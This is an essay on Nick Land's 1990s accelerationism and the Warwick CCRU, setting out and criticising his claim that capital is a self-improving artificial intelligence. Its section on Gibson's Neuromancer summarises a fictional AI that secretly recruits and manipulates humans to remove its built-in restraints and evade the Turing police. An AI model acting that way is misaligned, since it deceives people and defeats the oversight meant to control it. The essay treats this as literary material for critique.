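# Nick Land's 1990s accelerationism: capital as a runaway artificial intelligence

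## Nick Land, the Warwick group and the ideas they drew on

In essays from the early 1990s, the English philosopher Nick Land argued that capitalism is a machine intelligence that is assembling itself out of human labour, money and technology and will eventually not need people. He also argued that the intelligence at the end of this process acts from the future to shape the history that leads up to it.

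Land uses "capital" to mean the whole self-expanding process of investment, markets and machinery, rather than a stock of wealth or the people who own it. He held a post in a respected philosophy department, though the music journalist Simon Reynolds thought the idea of an invasion from the future read as if it came from "watching Terminator on acid". Land built the thesis from materials that other academics were also reading: the engineering theory of control, French philosophy of the 1970s, and a science-fiction novel.

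Land taught continental philosophy, the tradition that runs from Kant through Nietzsche and Heidegger to post-war French thought, at the University of Warwick from 1987. His doctorate was on Heidegger, and his only book of those years, *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), was on the French writer Georges Bataille. In *Renegade Academia*, a feature written in 1999, Reynolds (2009) says that Warwick had the largest graduate school in philosophy in Britain outside Oxford and that Land's reputation drew students to it. A colleague told Reynolds that Land went through a phase of prophesying the next worldwide market meltdown, which he deduced from the rhythm of earlier ones. By 1995 the department had a recognisable faction. In *Cyber seers*, a report for the *Times Higher*, Durham (1995) called its members "cybernetic materialists", and one graduate student said they included Land, Sadie Plant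 and "70 per cent of the graduate school".

### The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit

Plant was then a lecturer in cultural studies at Birmingham. She had written a book on the Situationists, a group of radical French artists and theorists, and was increasingly interested in women and computing. Warwick offered her a research fellowship and the prospect of her own research centre. She arrived in the autumn of 1995 with several of her Birmingham students, and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) began. Its members included Mark Fisher, later a widely read critic of capitalism; Steve Goodman, who makes electronic music as Kode9; Anna Greenspan; and Suzanne Livingston. Kodwo Eshun, a writer on black electronic music, was an associate. The CCRU ran reading groups and seminars, published a journal, and in 1996 staged a conference that alternated theory talks with DJ sets.

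The break with the university was partly administrative. Plant resigned in March 1997, before the committees had approved the centre, and Land took over as director for its last official year. Andrew Benjamin, who ran graduate studies in the department, told Reynolds that strictly speaking the CCRU had never existed, although an office some fifty metres from his own had its name on the door. The group enjoyed the idea that it did not exist. In *Simon’s interview with CCRU (1998)*, Reynolds reproduces a communiqué of November 1997 in which the group announced that the CCRU "does not, has not, and will never exist".

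The department did not regard the group's work as philosophy and could not count it when assessing its staff's publications. One staff member asked Livingston what neurology had to do with capitalism. In October 1997 the group held a conference off campus, in Wolverhampton, on a day when Land was due to explain the CCRU's research to a university seminar. Land cancelled the seminar, resigned, and left in 1998. The group, including Land, carried on from an office above a shop in Leamington Spa.

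Accounts of who founded the CCRU differ. Benjamin says the university set it up for Plant. Monoskop's *Cybernetic Culture Research Unit*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the arts, names Plant and Land as joint creators. *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops*, a scholarly essay, credits Plant with setting it up and says that Land then "led" it (the inverted commas are the essay's). CCRU's own *Communique One* (1998) denies that the group has any genealogy or "institutional dependency". Benjamin's account is the most convincing, because he knew the procedure at first hand and because Durham had reported Plant's coming appointment before the unit opened. Land was Plant's closest ally at Warwick and had already written with her, so he can fairly be called a co-founder in the intellectual sense, though hardly in the administrative one.

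### Which texts came first

Land published some of his ideas before the CCRU existed, as the list of sources at the front of *Fanged Noumena*, his collected essays, shows. It is easy to credit these ideas to the group because its story is more memorable.

| Text | First appearance |
|---|---|
| "Circuitries" | 1992, in *Pli*, Warwick's philosophy journal |
| "Machinic Desire" | 1993, in the academic journal *Textual Practice* |
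| "Meltdown" | May 1994 as a talk; 1997 in print, in the CCRU's series *Abstract Culture* |

Land gave the talk at the Virtual Futures conference at Warwick. According to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), he spoke at ten in the morning to an audience worn out by a rave in the student union the night before. The CCRU did not organise the conference. Graduate students ran the 1994 and 1995 events, and only the 1996 one was the CCRU's, although Urbanomic, Land's publisher, lists the Virtual Futures conferences among the unit's activities.

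Land had three years to revise "Meltdown" between the talk and the printed text, so anyone scoring his predictions can safely date its forecasts only from 1997. The wording also varies between versions. In the version on the CCRU's website, Land warns of something poised to "hack xenodata from your mitochondria"; the introduction to the collected essays quotes the line as "hack mitochondria from your DNA".

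Most people can read Land's texts from this period only because they were collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011). Ray Brassier and Maya B. Kronic (then Robin Mackay), philosophers who had both been associated with Land at Warwick, edited it for Urbanomic, which printed a first edition of a thousand copies. The title uses Kant's term for things as they are in themselves, beyond the reach of human experience. The texts date from 1987 to 2007. Fairly conventional essays on Kant, Heidegger and Nietzsche come first, followed by the cybernetic pieces of the early 1990s, experiments with numerology and invented alphabets, and finally some pieces that Land posted online. In their introduction, the editors admit that the texts had "languished in near-obscurity". The Paris End (2026) reported the launch that year of Vincent Lê's *Unknown Lands*, the first full-length appraisal of Land's philosophy.

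### Feedback

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics in the 1940s as a single science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its basic idea is feedback, in which some of a system's output returns to it as input. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room near a set temperature, turning the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. If a singer holds a microphone too close to the loudspeaker, the amplifier makes a faint hum louder, the microphone picks it up again, and within a second or so the hum becomes a howl.

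Wiener valued negative feedback, the kind a thermostat uses, and his followers treated positive feedback as a fault. Land quotes one of them, Kenneth Sayre, who wrote in 1976 that unchecked positive feedback leads to "the destruction of the system itself". Plant and Land reversed this preference in "Cyberpositive", a paper they first gave at a symposium on drug culture in 1992. According to Reynolds, they welcomed the tendency of market forces to create disorder and unsettle whatever tries to control them.

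"Circuitries" introduces a distinction that much of the later argument depends on, between short-range and long-range runaway. Land complains that the cyberneticians had conflated the two. The howl of audio feedback is a short-range runaway, which grows until the amplifier reaches its limit and produces nothing new. In a long-range runaway, growth changes the thing that is growing, so the old limits may no longer apply. An example is a workshop that uses its lathe to build a better lathe, then uses that one to build a better one still. Land's own examples are Nietzsche's will to power, Freud's death drive, and the "dissipative structures" of the chemist Ilya Prigogine, which are patterns that last only while energy flows through them. Only Prigogine's structures are established science, and they support Land's case less than he suggests. For example, the rolling cells that form in a pan of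 heated oil are new order arising from instability, but under steady heat they can settle into a regular pattern, and they do not redesign themselves. The distinction is still a good one, but Land has yet to show that markets and machinery are long-range runaways.

### Desire and deterritorialization

*Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, attacks the Freudian view that people desire what they lack and that this lack leads back to their parents. Deleuze and Guattari held that desire produces things by connecting working parts, as when a baby's mouth joins a breast and milk flows. They called each such connection a "machine", whether its parts are flesh, metal or institutions. If someone wants coffee in the morning, a Freudian might ask what lack the coffee fills, while Deleuze and Guattari would look at how the desire connects a hand,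 a kettle, a shop, a shipping line and a hillside in Colombia. On this view, desire is already part of the economy and needs no person at its centre. Land took the impersonal side of this idea further. In "Circuitries" he calls desiring-production "the impersonal pilot of history".

*Anti-Oedipus* also supplied the word deterritorialization, for the loosening of people, things and customs from their fixed places and codes. When a woman leaves the village where her family has always farmed and takes a job in a city warehouse, her work is no longer tied to the land or to the obligations that went with it, and any employer can buy it by the hour. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism did this more thoroughly than any earlier society. They thought it also tied people down again through the nation, the family and the law, as when the warehouse worker acquires a passport and a mortgage. They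 called this reterritorialization.

In a passage that Land reproduces in "Meltdown", Deleuze and Guattari ask what a revolutionary should do if capitalism both loosens and binds. One option is to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do. The other is to push the loosening further than capitalism itself has, or, in a phrase they borrow from Nietzsche, to "accelerate the process".

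That passage is a slender base for a political programme. It consists largely of questions, its suggestion that things have not gone far enough opens with "perhaps", and Deleuze and Guattari later had second thoughts. Their next volume, *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), repeatedly warns against tearing structures down too quickly. Land's essay "Making it with Death" (1993) quotes three of these warnings, from three successive pages, and treats them as a loss of nerve. He traced the problem to the book's new account of Nazism as a desire for destruction that had escaped all restraint. He argued that once people accept this account, any moralist can tell them to restrain their desires or turn into Hitler. Land's essays therefore draw on Deleuze and Guattari's position of 1972 and deliberately leave out their caution of 1980.

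### Wintermute and the Turing police

Land took a plot from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). Wintermute is one half of a powerful artificial intelligence owned by a decaying family dynasty, some of whose members are frozen between periods awake. A partition keeps the halves apart so that the whole cannot grow beyond control, and an international force, the Turing police, exists to stop any AI from getting free. Wintermute cannot remove its own restraints, so it works through people. It speaks through a ruined war veteran, recruits a burnt-out hacker and a hired fighter, and has them launch a virus that lets it merge with its other half. The humans have their own reasons for taking the job, including money and a medical cure, and for most of the book they do not know its purpose.

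In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, the law limits how intelligent an AI may become, and the Turing police enforce it. Wintermute, one of these AIs, hires people to remove its limits.

Land saw in this a model of how people might bring about an intelligence without intending to. In "Meltdown", artificial intelligence appears with "the Turing cops already waiting", and has to be cunning from the start. The police become one branch of the Human Security System, Land's name for everything that holds the process back, from the state to the ordinary sense of self. The analogy fails in one important respect. In Gibson's story, a member of the family deliberately built into Wintermute the urge to merge with its other half. Capital, as Land describes it, has no such designer, so the analogy does not account for where capital's supposed drive comes from.

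### How to read theory-fiction

The CCRU called this kind of writing theory-fiction, meaning argument made through science-fiction scenes and invented jargon as well as ordinary reasoning. Land regarded the fiction as more than decoration. He told Reynolds that "Marx is obviously a science fiction writer", and he held that every great philosopher produces an important fiction. The group later developed the idea of hyperstition, a fiction that helps to make itself true. "Meltdown" changes register without warning. One paragraph makes historical claims about governments in the 1980s, another quotes an engineer on nanotechnology, and a third addresses the reader as a character on the run in a ruined Los Angeles. Readers need to distinguish its factual claims from scenes that are not meant to be supported by evidence.

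The second sentence of "Meltdown" is a fair sample: "Logistically accelerating techno-economic interactivity crumbles social order in auto-sophisticating machine runaway." "Techno-economic interactivity" is the traffic between technology and trade, each of which stimulates the other. "Runaway" is positive feedback. "Auto-sophisticating" means that the machinery becomes more complex through its own operation. "Logistically" could refer to supply and transport or to the growth curve that mathematicians call logistic, and probably Land was happy with both. In plain English: *technology and trade speed each other up, the resulting system keeps making itself more elaborate, and established ways of living together fall apart under the strain.*

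Put like that, the sentence makes three claims. Few economic historians would dispute the first, that technology and trade stimulate each other. The second, that this process breaks up settled societies, is large but familiar from Marx. Land stakes his argument on the third, that the system improves itself. The original states all three together with equal force. It also mentions nobody inventing, buying or voting, so Land assumes through his grammar much of what he needs to prove.

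Judith Williamson, a cultural historian who argued with the group in public several times, made a related complaint to Reynolds. She said the CCRU took ideas from chaos and complexity theory that describe physical processes, used them as metaphors, and then denied that they were metaphors. Goodman replied that the analysis was "materialist", because parallel processes occur at every scale, from the geological to the cultural. Each is right about some of the terms. Feedback in a market is literal, because rising prices can attract buyers, who push prices higher. But a "virus" that infects politics is a figure of speech unless someone explains what is copying itself and how.

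None of this writing was called accelerationism in the 1990s. "Meltdown" offers seventeen labels for the tendency it favours, among them "meltdown acceleration", "wintermutation" and "lesbian vampirism", but none of them caught on. The critical theorist Benjamin Noys supplied the lasting name between about 2008 and 2010, as a criticism of thinkers who hoped to get beyond capitalism by intensifying it. The editors of Land's essays still put the word in inverted commas in 2011.

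## Why Land called capital an artificial intelligence

Land thinks capital is a long-range runaway process, unlike a thermostat, which stabilises, or a speculative bubble, which burns out.

A thermostat is set to hold a room at 20 degrees. Someone opens a window for a minute, and the temperature drops to 16. If the heating closes half of the remaining gap every ten minutes, the room reaches 18 degrees, then 19, then 19.5, and the disturbance dies away.

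In a speculative bubble, the disturbance grows. A share that costs £10 rises by £1 in a month. The rise attracts buyers, whose money pushes the price up by £2 the next month, then by £4 and then by £8, until the share costs £25, although the company still makes the same product. Each rise needs about twice as much new money as the one before, so the supply of buyers soon runs out and the price falls back towards £10.

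A firm that makes machine tools might own 100 machines and use its profit to add 10 per cent more each year, giving it about 259 after ten years. A rival might start the same way but also keep improving the design, so that its machines get better at building machines and its growth rate rises by a fifth every year, from 10 per cent to 12, then to 14.4. After ten years it would have about 953. Land would care less about the total than about how little the new machines resemble the original hundred. He writes that in a long-range runaway "the self is perpetuated as something redesigned".

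In this arithmetic, the rival pulls ahead only while each improvement is as easy to find as the last. If good ideas become scarcer, its growth levels off like the bubble's, only more slowly. A definition can't show that real economies behave like the rival, so Land needs a separate argument for that.

### The argument in four steps

Land never sets out the argument in order. The version below reconstructs it from "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown", with the wording that supports each step.

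1. Intelligence is something that matter does, and it does not require a conscious self. Land calls thought "a function of the real, something that matter can do".
2. Markets solve problems with nobody in charge. Land says that markets belong to the economy's infrastructure and are "its immanent intelligence", meaning an intelligence in the workings of the thing itself, with no planner above it.
3. Competition makes firms turn profit into better machinery, and wages give them a reason to replace people. Under these conditions, Land writes, technology becomes "a substitute for human activity accounted as wage costs".
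4. So the circuit of profit and investment builds intelligence, and needs people less as it grows. Markets "learn to manufacture intelligence", and man is "something for it to overcome: a problem, drag".

The idea that markets solve problems is less strange than Land's wording. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic example in 1945. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and canning firms worldwide use less of it or switch to something else, although hardly any of them know about the mine and nobody has worked out who should economise. Land concluded that markets are to an economy roughly what the cortex is to a person. He said that keeping the factories but abolishing the market, as socialists planned, was like freeing workers from their illusions by cutting out part of their brains.

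### Why greed and ownership do not matter

Land attributed the drive for profit to the capitalist system rather than to the greed of individual capitalists. In "Machinic Desire" he asks what could be more impersonal than a rich financier "striving to double $10 billion", and he calls such a person a servo-mechanism, a device that automatically corrects itself towards a target. The second $10 billion buys almost nothing that the first did not, and the financier pursues it because the position requires it. A fund manager who stopped seeking returns would lose clients to one who carried on.

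Land also expected ownership to become so widely spread and anonymous that it would be a formality. A nurse whose pension fund holds shares in three thousand companies owns a piece of each but directs none. Even people who live off investments benefit, according to "Meltdown", "only by conforming to the axiomatic of neutral profit maximization", that is, by putting money where it earns most. According to Epoch Magazine, Land increasingly treats trade, labour, finance and law as "surface effects" of a runaway process, though he does not deny that they are real.

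This is an argument from selection. It requires only that owners who want something other than growth end up owning less, not that every owner wants growth. It holds only to the extent that owners face competition, since a family with a secure monopoly can spend its profits on luxuries for generations.

### What the Austrian economists add

Most of the economic vocabulary in "Meltdown" comes from outside Austrian economics, a free-market school that began in Vienna in the 1870s. That vocabulary includes "lock-in" and "increasing returns", terms economists use for markets where an early lead reinforces itself. Land's debt to the Austrians is clearer in his later writing and in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, an exchange with Vincent Lê that Lê published. There Land names Hayek as the Austrian closest to him in spirit, because of Hayek's feeling for order that arises without a plan.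 He considers Ludwig von Mises the school's greatest system-builder and credits Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk with "brilliant insights about the nature of capital".

Böhm-Bawerk's best-known insight is that people produce more when they work in a roundabout way. A man who fishes with his hands might catch three fish a day. If he lives on dried fish for a week while he makes a net, he might then catch ten a day. He could take an even longer route by first making a loom to weave nets. On this view, capital is the growing series of intermediate steps between working and enjoying what the work produces.

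Lê adds the step that turns this into a theory of machine intelligence. The fisherman makes a net to eat, but a company that sells nets in a competitive market has to put most of its profit into better net-making equipment, or a rival will do so and undercut it. Improving the equipment becomes the purpose, and feeding people becomes one way to fund it. Lê compares this reversal to an idea from AI safety research, associated with Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, that an intelligence with almost any final goal will pursue certain intermediate goals because they help it achieve that goal.

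Land told Lê that he agreed with a huge amount of this but would not treat it as a description of what happens. He complained that governments treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and spend the proceeds on other things instead of reinvesting them. On this account, the reinvestment of profit is a tendency that politics can hold back for long periods.

The Austrians also support Land's view only in part. Mises thought that everything a market does comes down to the conscious choices of individuals, and Lê points out that he repeatedly rejected the idea that the market is an autonomous machine. A follower of Mises could accept the whole account of the nets and still hold that only the people think.

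### Can matter think, and can a market?

Alex Williams discusses the philosophical objections in "Escape Velocities" (2013), an essay for the art journal e-flux. Ray Brassier, who co-edited Land's essays, argues that if thought is just one more difference within matter, then everything thinks to some extent. Land then cannot explain what separates reasoning, which can be valid or invalid, from a physical event such as a landslide.

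The objection is strong against Land's wider metaphysics but weaker against his argument about capital. Land says that thought is something matter *can* do, which allows that only some arrangements of matter think. Computer programs now prove difficult theorems, and people can check the proofs without first showing that the programs are conscious. But Land has no rule for telling which arrangements think, so he cannot simply assume that markets do.

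Williams also reports an argument by the philosopher Reza Negarestani that a runaway process built on computation should fail to track reality. Computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements, whereas natural processes are continuous, and in a complex system a tiny rounding error can grow until the model no longer matches the world. But rounding error limits long-range prediction, and Land's circuit doesn't need to predict far ahead. It needs to try things and keep the profitable ones. The recent successes of AI have also all come from machines that round off.

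It is harder to say why trial and error should count as intelligence. A reader who commented on Lê's *Capitalism as Singularity*, a short post introducing an interview, asked why anyone should use the word at all. Evolution and markets both find good solutions without needing to understand them, because surviving organisms pass on useful genes and surviving firms keep useful methods. A defender of Land can answer that finding good solutions to many different problems is a reasonable definition of intelligence. Markets have some intelligence by that definition, but they fail to register some problems that a moderately clever person would notice. For example, prices give a factory no sign that anything is wrong when it poisons a river nobody owns.

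Capital has no obvious goal comparable to a thermostat's setting. Land answers in a later essay, *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, that "It grows in order to grow". An essay published by Historical Materialism, a Marxist journal, describes Land's capital as having "purposiveness without final purpose", adapting Kant's phrase for things that look designed although nobody can say what for. But a forest fire also grows without aiming to. One fair test of whether a system has a goal is whether it finds another route when something blocks the first. Investment passes this test to a degree, since money moves elsewhere if one country taxes profits heavily. Mises would reply that investors moved the money, each for their own reasons, and Land's essays contain no good answer to this objection.

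### Monopoly and stagnation

Mark Fisher, a former member of the CCRU, criticised Land's economics in his essay *Terminator vs Avatar*, which Urbanomic reprinted in its accelerationist anthology. He objected that near-monopolies dominate capitalism as it exists, and that it works as an "anti-market". If he is right, Land described an idealised competitive market and mistook it for capitalism. A firm without serious rivals is under little pressure to spend its profit on better machines.

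In "Cybergothic", another of the collected essays, Land places "capital oligopoly" beside bureaucracy among the security structures of the old order. He therefore treats monopoly as something that holds capital back, and elsewhere he declares that "Only proto-capitalism has ever been critiqued". This argument is too convenient, because no economy could count against the theory if every competitive market is evidence for it and every monopoly is a remnant of the old order that will disappear.

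A better reply to Fisher's objection is that the argument needs competition, which can exist among very large companies. A few such companies build the leading AI systems, with considerable help from governments, and they have competed fiercely to build better ones. The objection refutes Land's picture of free markets but doesn't quite refute the claim that competition drives the development of machinery.

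Low wages cause a separate difficulty because they can make automation unprofitable. If a sewing robot costs $50,000 a year to run and the four workers it would replace earn $12,000 between them, the factory keeps the workers. Land once wrote as if this were central. According to Verso Books' *On Nick Land*, his early work describes a capitalism that is protected by borders and police and imports undervalued labour. Such a system can put off automation for a long time, though it has less reason to as robots get cheaper.

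In 2013, Williams complained that Land had promised a flood of novelty, but capitalism had delivered "marginally improved consumer gadgetry" amid political inertia and ecological decline. Williams thought Land had ignored the half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory in which capitalism reimposes social constraints, as when deregulation in the 1980s accompanied a revival of Victorian family values.

This complaint has aged badly as a judgement on technology. By late 2026 AI systems had settled mathematical problems open for decades and were writing most of the code at the companies that develop them. Those companies are the nearest thing yet to the toolmaker that keeps redesigning its own machines. The social half of the complaint has lasted better, since the same companies sell much of this intelligence to individuals as a personal assistant, which hardly dissolves the self.

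Land was not always sure of his theory. He told Lê that he had once shared the fear that politics was simply destroying capitalism, and that the arrival of large language models now makes this despair look "a bit overstated". He should not have needed that reassurance if he held the theory in its strong form.

### Buyers, workers and law

In *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, an article in the Lithuanian philosophy journal *Problemos*, Tuomas (2022) argues that capital cannot circulate without human labour. He takes the fact that workers can still strike as evidence that capital has not become independent of people. He adds that the climate crisis, which capital's growth has caused, may stop that growth before machines surpass the people who make them.

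Land would have agreed that capital still depended on labour in the 1990s. "Cybergothic" says that even very complex machines "remain locked into parasitic dependence upon human social processes", because they cannot yet reproduce by themselves. The dispute is over whether that dependence is permanent. Tuomas's evidence shows that capital needs workers now, while Land's conclusion is about a trend.

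Some Marxists are closer to Land here than to Tuomas. In *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff study what AI does to Marx's theory of labour and value. They argue that, on its present course, AI will make humanity obsolete or turn it into a species of enhanced wage-workers, unless a communist revolution prevents it. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, describes their subject as a capitalist project "beyond and without human involvement". The theorists Poliks and Trillo go further and deny that capital has any essential tie to labour. In a passage quoted in e-flux, they call it "an algorithmic germ" that could live in people, bacteria or silicon. They answer the labour objection largely by redefining capital, since almost anything that profits from a difference between two places would then count as capital.

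If machines replaced every worker, nobody would have wages to spend, but firms could still sell to each other. A mine can sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. Such a loop could in principle grow without any household buying anything, so the loss of human buyers is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Land noticed a version of this problem: each business wants the public to spend lavishly, while the system as a whole depends on the same people being cheap workers.

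The loop could not run without law, because each sale transfers a legal title and somebody must enforce the contract if the steel does not arrive. The Austrian school's view of markets makes this dependence a bigger problem for Land. *The Calculation Debate in a New Century* (Truitt and Busk, 2026) describes the Austrian position as holding that economic calculation is impossible without private property in the means of production. The prices that are supposed to make a market intelligent therefore depend on property, which depends on courts and police run by people.

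Land accepts most of this. He told Lê that ordinary property exists by permission of a political authority, and he criticised the Austrians for writing as if politics could be left out. His answer is "sovereign property", an idea he takes from the blogger Curtis Yarvin. A corporation would need nobody's permission to own such property because it would defend it as a state defends its territory. This describes what capital would need to be independent of political authority, but doesn't show that capital is acquiring it. Land's historical argument is stronger. He suggests that capitalism started in northern Italy because the city-states could not agree on anything, so an engineer turned away by one city could sell his invention to its enemy. Capital needs some state to enforce its contracts, but when there are many rival states, it may not need the goodwill of any particular one.

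### Resembling an AI, producing AI, being an AI

d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, reports Land's long-held belief that "capitalism is AI", and Tuomas quotes him telling an interviewer that the two are the same process. People who repeat the slogan often mean something weaker.

Capital plausibly resembles an AI, since both process information and adjust to results in ways that nobody fully controls. But the comparison has limits, even for economists who admire markets. As Rajagopalan's guest in *Pete Boettke on Austrian Economics and the Knowledge Problem*, the Austrian School economist Peter Boettke argues that AI models will not solve the problem markets exist to handle, which is how to use knowledge scattered among millions of people. If he is right, much of a market's intelligence belongs to the people in it.

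Capital now demonstrably *produces* AI, though publicly funded researchers kept neural network research going through decades when investors took little interest.

Land needs the claim that capital *is* an AI, and evidence for weaker claims, such as that capital produces AI, does not establish it. In *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, thedangerousmaybe takes the identity seriously and asks what kind of truth it could be. Land asserts it with the certainty of a definitional truth like "all bachelors are unmarried", though it is not one. The proposed answer is that future experience will show it to have been true by definition from the start, which makes it a hyperstition.

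Land's claim that capital is an artificial intelligence could be read as an identity of the kind the philosopher Saul Kripke described in the 1970s, one that could not have been otherwise but still had to be discovered. Kripke's examples include the identity of water with H2O, which chemists established by finding a structure that explains how water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Land proposes that capital and artificial intelligence share the structure of a circuit that redesigns itself. This is too general to show that they are identical, because evolution by natural selection also fits it.

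A reader who replied to thedangerousmaybe suggested a more modest reading, closer to Deleuze. On this reading, capitalism contains tendencies that push towards something like AI, and whatever emerges will change capitalism too, so there is no hidden identity to uncover. This keeps Land's account of reinvestment and automation, the best-supported part of his argument, but drops the idea that a single intelligence has been at work all along.

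## The techno-capital singularity and the "invasion from the future"

Land's most quoted claim about time comes from "Machinic Desire", where he writes that what people take for capitalism's history is really "an invasion from the future". The invader is an "artificial intelligent space", which has to put itself together using only what its enemy has.

By the end of the essay Land calls this space cyberspace, the global market after it has merged with computer networks. Everything it needs to build itself, from factories to programmers, already exists. Popular retellings tend to turn this space into a character. d'Ancona explains the line as "retro-causality", in which AI communicates with its own future to forge a world where people no longer matter. non.copyriot's *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital*, a left-wing commentary, takes Land's view to be that the present makes sense only to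 an observer who has travelled back in time. Land's sentence mentions neither a message nor a traveller. A few pages earlier, he even describes movement in the opposite direction, writing that AI will not turn up in a software laboratory because people are heading towards the place "where it is already lurking, in the future".

It is understandable, though, that some readers picture a time machine. "Circuitries" ends with the question of how it would feel "to be smuggled back out of the future" as a guerrilla in human disguise, which is roughly the plot of *The Terminator*, a film Land used repeatedly.

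### How an end could shape its own beginning

The argument begins with Freud, who thought the nervous system works to get rid of stimulation. A hungry baby cries until somebody feeds it, so a future result, a full stomach, determines when the crying stops. Land generalises this to say that drives follow "control circuits passing through outcomes yet to come". He thinks Freud paid too much attention to drives that return the body to rest. He is more interested in addiction, because each satisfaction leaves the addict wanting more than before.

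Land then brings in the virtual, Deleuze's term for what is real and has effects without being actually present. A reusable hand warmer is a rough example. Its pouch holds a salt solution that is still liquid well below the temperature at which it normally solidifies. Bending the metal disc inside makes crystals spread through the liquid, which gives off heat. Before that there are no crystals, but the tendency to form them is a real property of the liquid.

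Land treats the end of capitalism's history in the same way. A planet-wide machine order is the last thing to happen, yet he calls it "virtually efficient throughout the duration of this process", using "efficient" in its old philosophical sense of causing something. "Invasion" is therefore almost a technical term for the virtual entering the actual.

The step from the virtual to the future is weak. The hand warmer's tendency to crystallize is a property of the liquid in its present state. If somebody cuts the pouch open and rinses it out, the crystals never form, but the tendency was just as real. A cause that exists whether or not the future event happens is not located in the future.

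### Time travel, attractors and forecasts

Taken literally, the sentence asserts retrocausation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. Some physicists have proposed this to explain quantum experiments, but only for particles. Land himself rejects the literal reading in *Templexity* (2014), a short book on Shanghai and the time-travel film *Looper*. The book, which Land, Livingston and Greenspan (2024) reprinted in *Visions of Futures Past*, uses "templexity" to mean tangled time. Land writes that "Real templexity cannot be time-travel", because the laws of thermodynamics apply to it.

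Land still uses time travel as a model. In Tim Powers's novel *The Anubis Gates*, a scholar goes back to meet a poet and, while waiting in a tavern, writes out one of the poet's works from memory. His copy seems to be the original, so nobody ever composed the poem. Land thinks capital gets closer to having no origin as it mechanises, because machines increasingly make the machines. But robots that build robots still come from earlier robots, and those came from engineers. Each round of investment happens later than the one before, so capital's history is not a closed loop like the poem's.

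Land also argues that cities reverse time in a sense. Gas released into an empty tank spreads out until it is uniform. In a film of this played backwards, the atoms gather into clumps, much as people gather into towns. In an essay on Land's spirals, Ireland (2017) quotes a similar passage, in which Land asks whether any local growth of order amounts to "time-reversal". Local order does not reverse time, or not in a way that helps his argument. A refrigerator creates order inside by warming the kitchen, but events inside it still happen in the usual order, with the milk getting cold after someone puts it in.

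On a more plausible reading, the singularity is an attractor, a state that a system approaches from many different starting points. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Anyone who knows the shape of the bowl can predict this without knowing where the marble started, so people naturally say that the bottom draws the marble in, although gravity and the slope produce all of its motion. Land would then be claiming that competitive economies end in machine intelligence more or less wherever they begin.

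Convergence needs no strange physics, but it is hard to test with only one world economy. The United States and China have very different political systems and are building similar AI, which is mild evidence of convergence. The evidence would be stronger if they did not copy each other.

The marble comparison also conflicts with the rest of Land's theory. The marble has a predictable destination because the bowl keeps its shape, but a long-range runaway is supposed to keep redesigning itself. Land writes in "Machinic Desire" that the future of such processes "derides all precedent". If so, it is unclear how he can know that this one leads to artificial intelligence rather than to collapse or to something nobody has thought of. Ireland answers that the process looks like a breakdown when seen from inside and like a pattern assembling itself when seen from outside. She quotes Plant and Land: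 "Catastrophe is the past coming apart. Anastrophe is the future coming together." This describes the two points of view well, but it does not explain how Land could take the outside one when he was inside the process like everyone else.

The third reading needs only expectations about the future, which act in the present. A thermostat's target of 20 degrees is a present setting on the dial, and it would be the same if the boiler broke and the room never warmed up. Investors' forecasts work similarly. Suppose investors expect a planned data centre to pay them $110 million in a year, and they want a 10 per cent return. They will put in $100 million now, which the builder can spend on concrete, chips and wages. If they come to expect $220 million, the builder will have $200 million to spend, although it still has not sold anything.

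In 1993, Land described prices as "introducing the future as an abstract magnitude". This is accurate as an account of finance, but it doesn't require the future to act on the present. In the late 1990s, for example, telecommunications companies laid enormous lengths of optical cable for internet traffic that they expected soon, and several went bankrupt before enough of it arrived. Their forecasts led them to build the networks even though the forecasts were wrong.

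Expectations can therefore produce much of the effect Land attributes to the future, but they can do so for anything people expect to be profitable, including canals and tulips. They also depend on people, who may change their minds.

### Hyperstition

The CCRU extended the idea from prices to stories. Land has described hyperstition as an experimental science of self-fulfilling prophecies. The textbook example is a bank run, in which a false rumour that a bank is failing makes depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. With hyperstition, however, nobody needs to believe the story at first. Gibson's readers knew that *Neuromancer* was a novel, but it gave programmers and investors a word, "cyberspace", and a picture of something to build.

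Ireland defines hyperstition as "the production of cause from effect". In the cases that can be checked, however, the cause is a story already in circulation, and it can bring about only what people are able to do. Enthusiasm for a perpetual-motion machine, for example, cannot produce one. It is also easy to collect the fictions that came true and forget the rest.

Technology investors now read Land, so his own influence would be a test case for the "invasion from the future." According to d'Ancona, he told an interviewer that anyone who thinks his ideas passed into Silicon Valley has the direction wrong: "That stuff is coming back to us." Land was either denying that he influenced Silicon Valley or restating his claim that the future is invading the present.

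### What "Teleoplexy" added

Land wrote about the same themes more carefully in "Teleoplexy" (2014), an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's accelerationist anthology *#ACCELERATE#*. The title combines complexity with teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes. Land gives it several meanings at once. The most useful is an "emergent teleology", which he equates with what biologists call teleonomy, the appearance of purpose in something nobody planned. Hearts look designed for pumping because animals with feeble hearts left fewer descendants. In the same way, competition between firms could make capitalism look as if it were aiming at machine intelligence.

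Selection can give a process a direction without a goal, which partly answers Tuomas's criticism that Land's singularity is teleological. But selection does not guarantee where the process will end up. Evolution, for example, has made many parasites simpler than their ancestors.

In "Teleoplexy", Land also argues that an asset's price contains guesses about values that do not "yet" exist, and that these guesses acquire "a power of command" over what people do now. non.copyriot, which is hostile to Land's politics, finds this part of his description reasonably accurate, but adds that finance can speed up while falling profits and rising debts slow down the rest of the economy.

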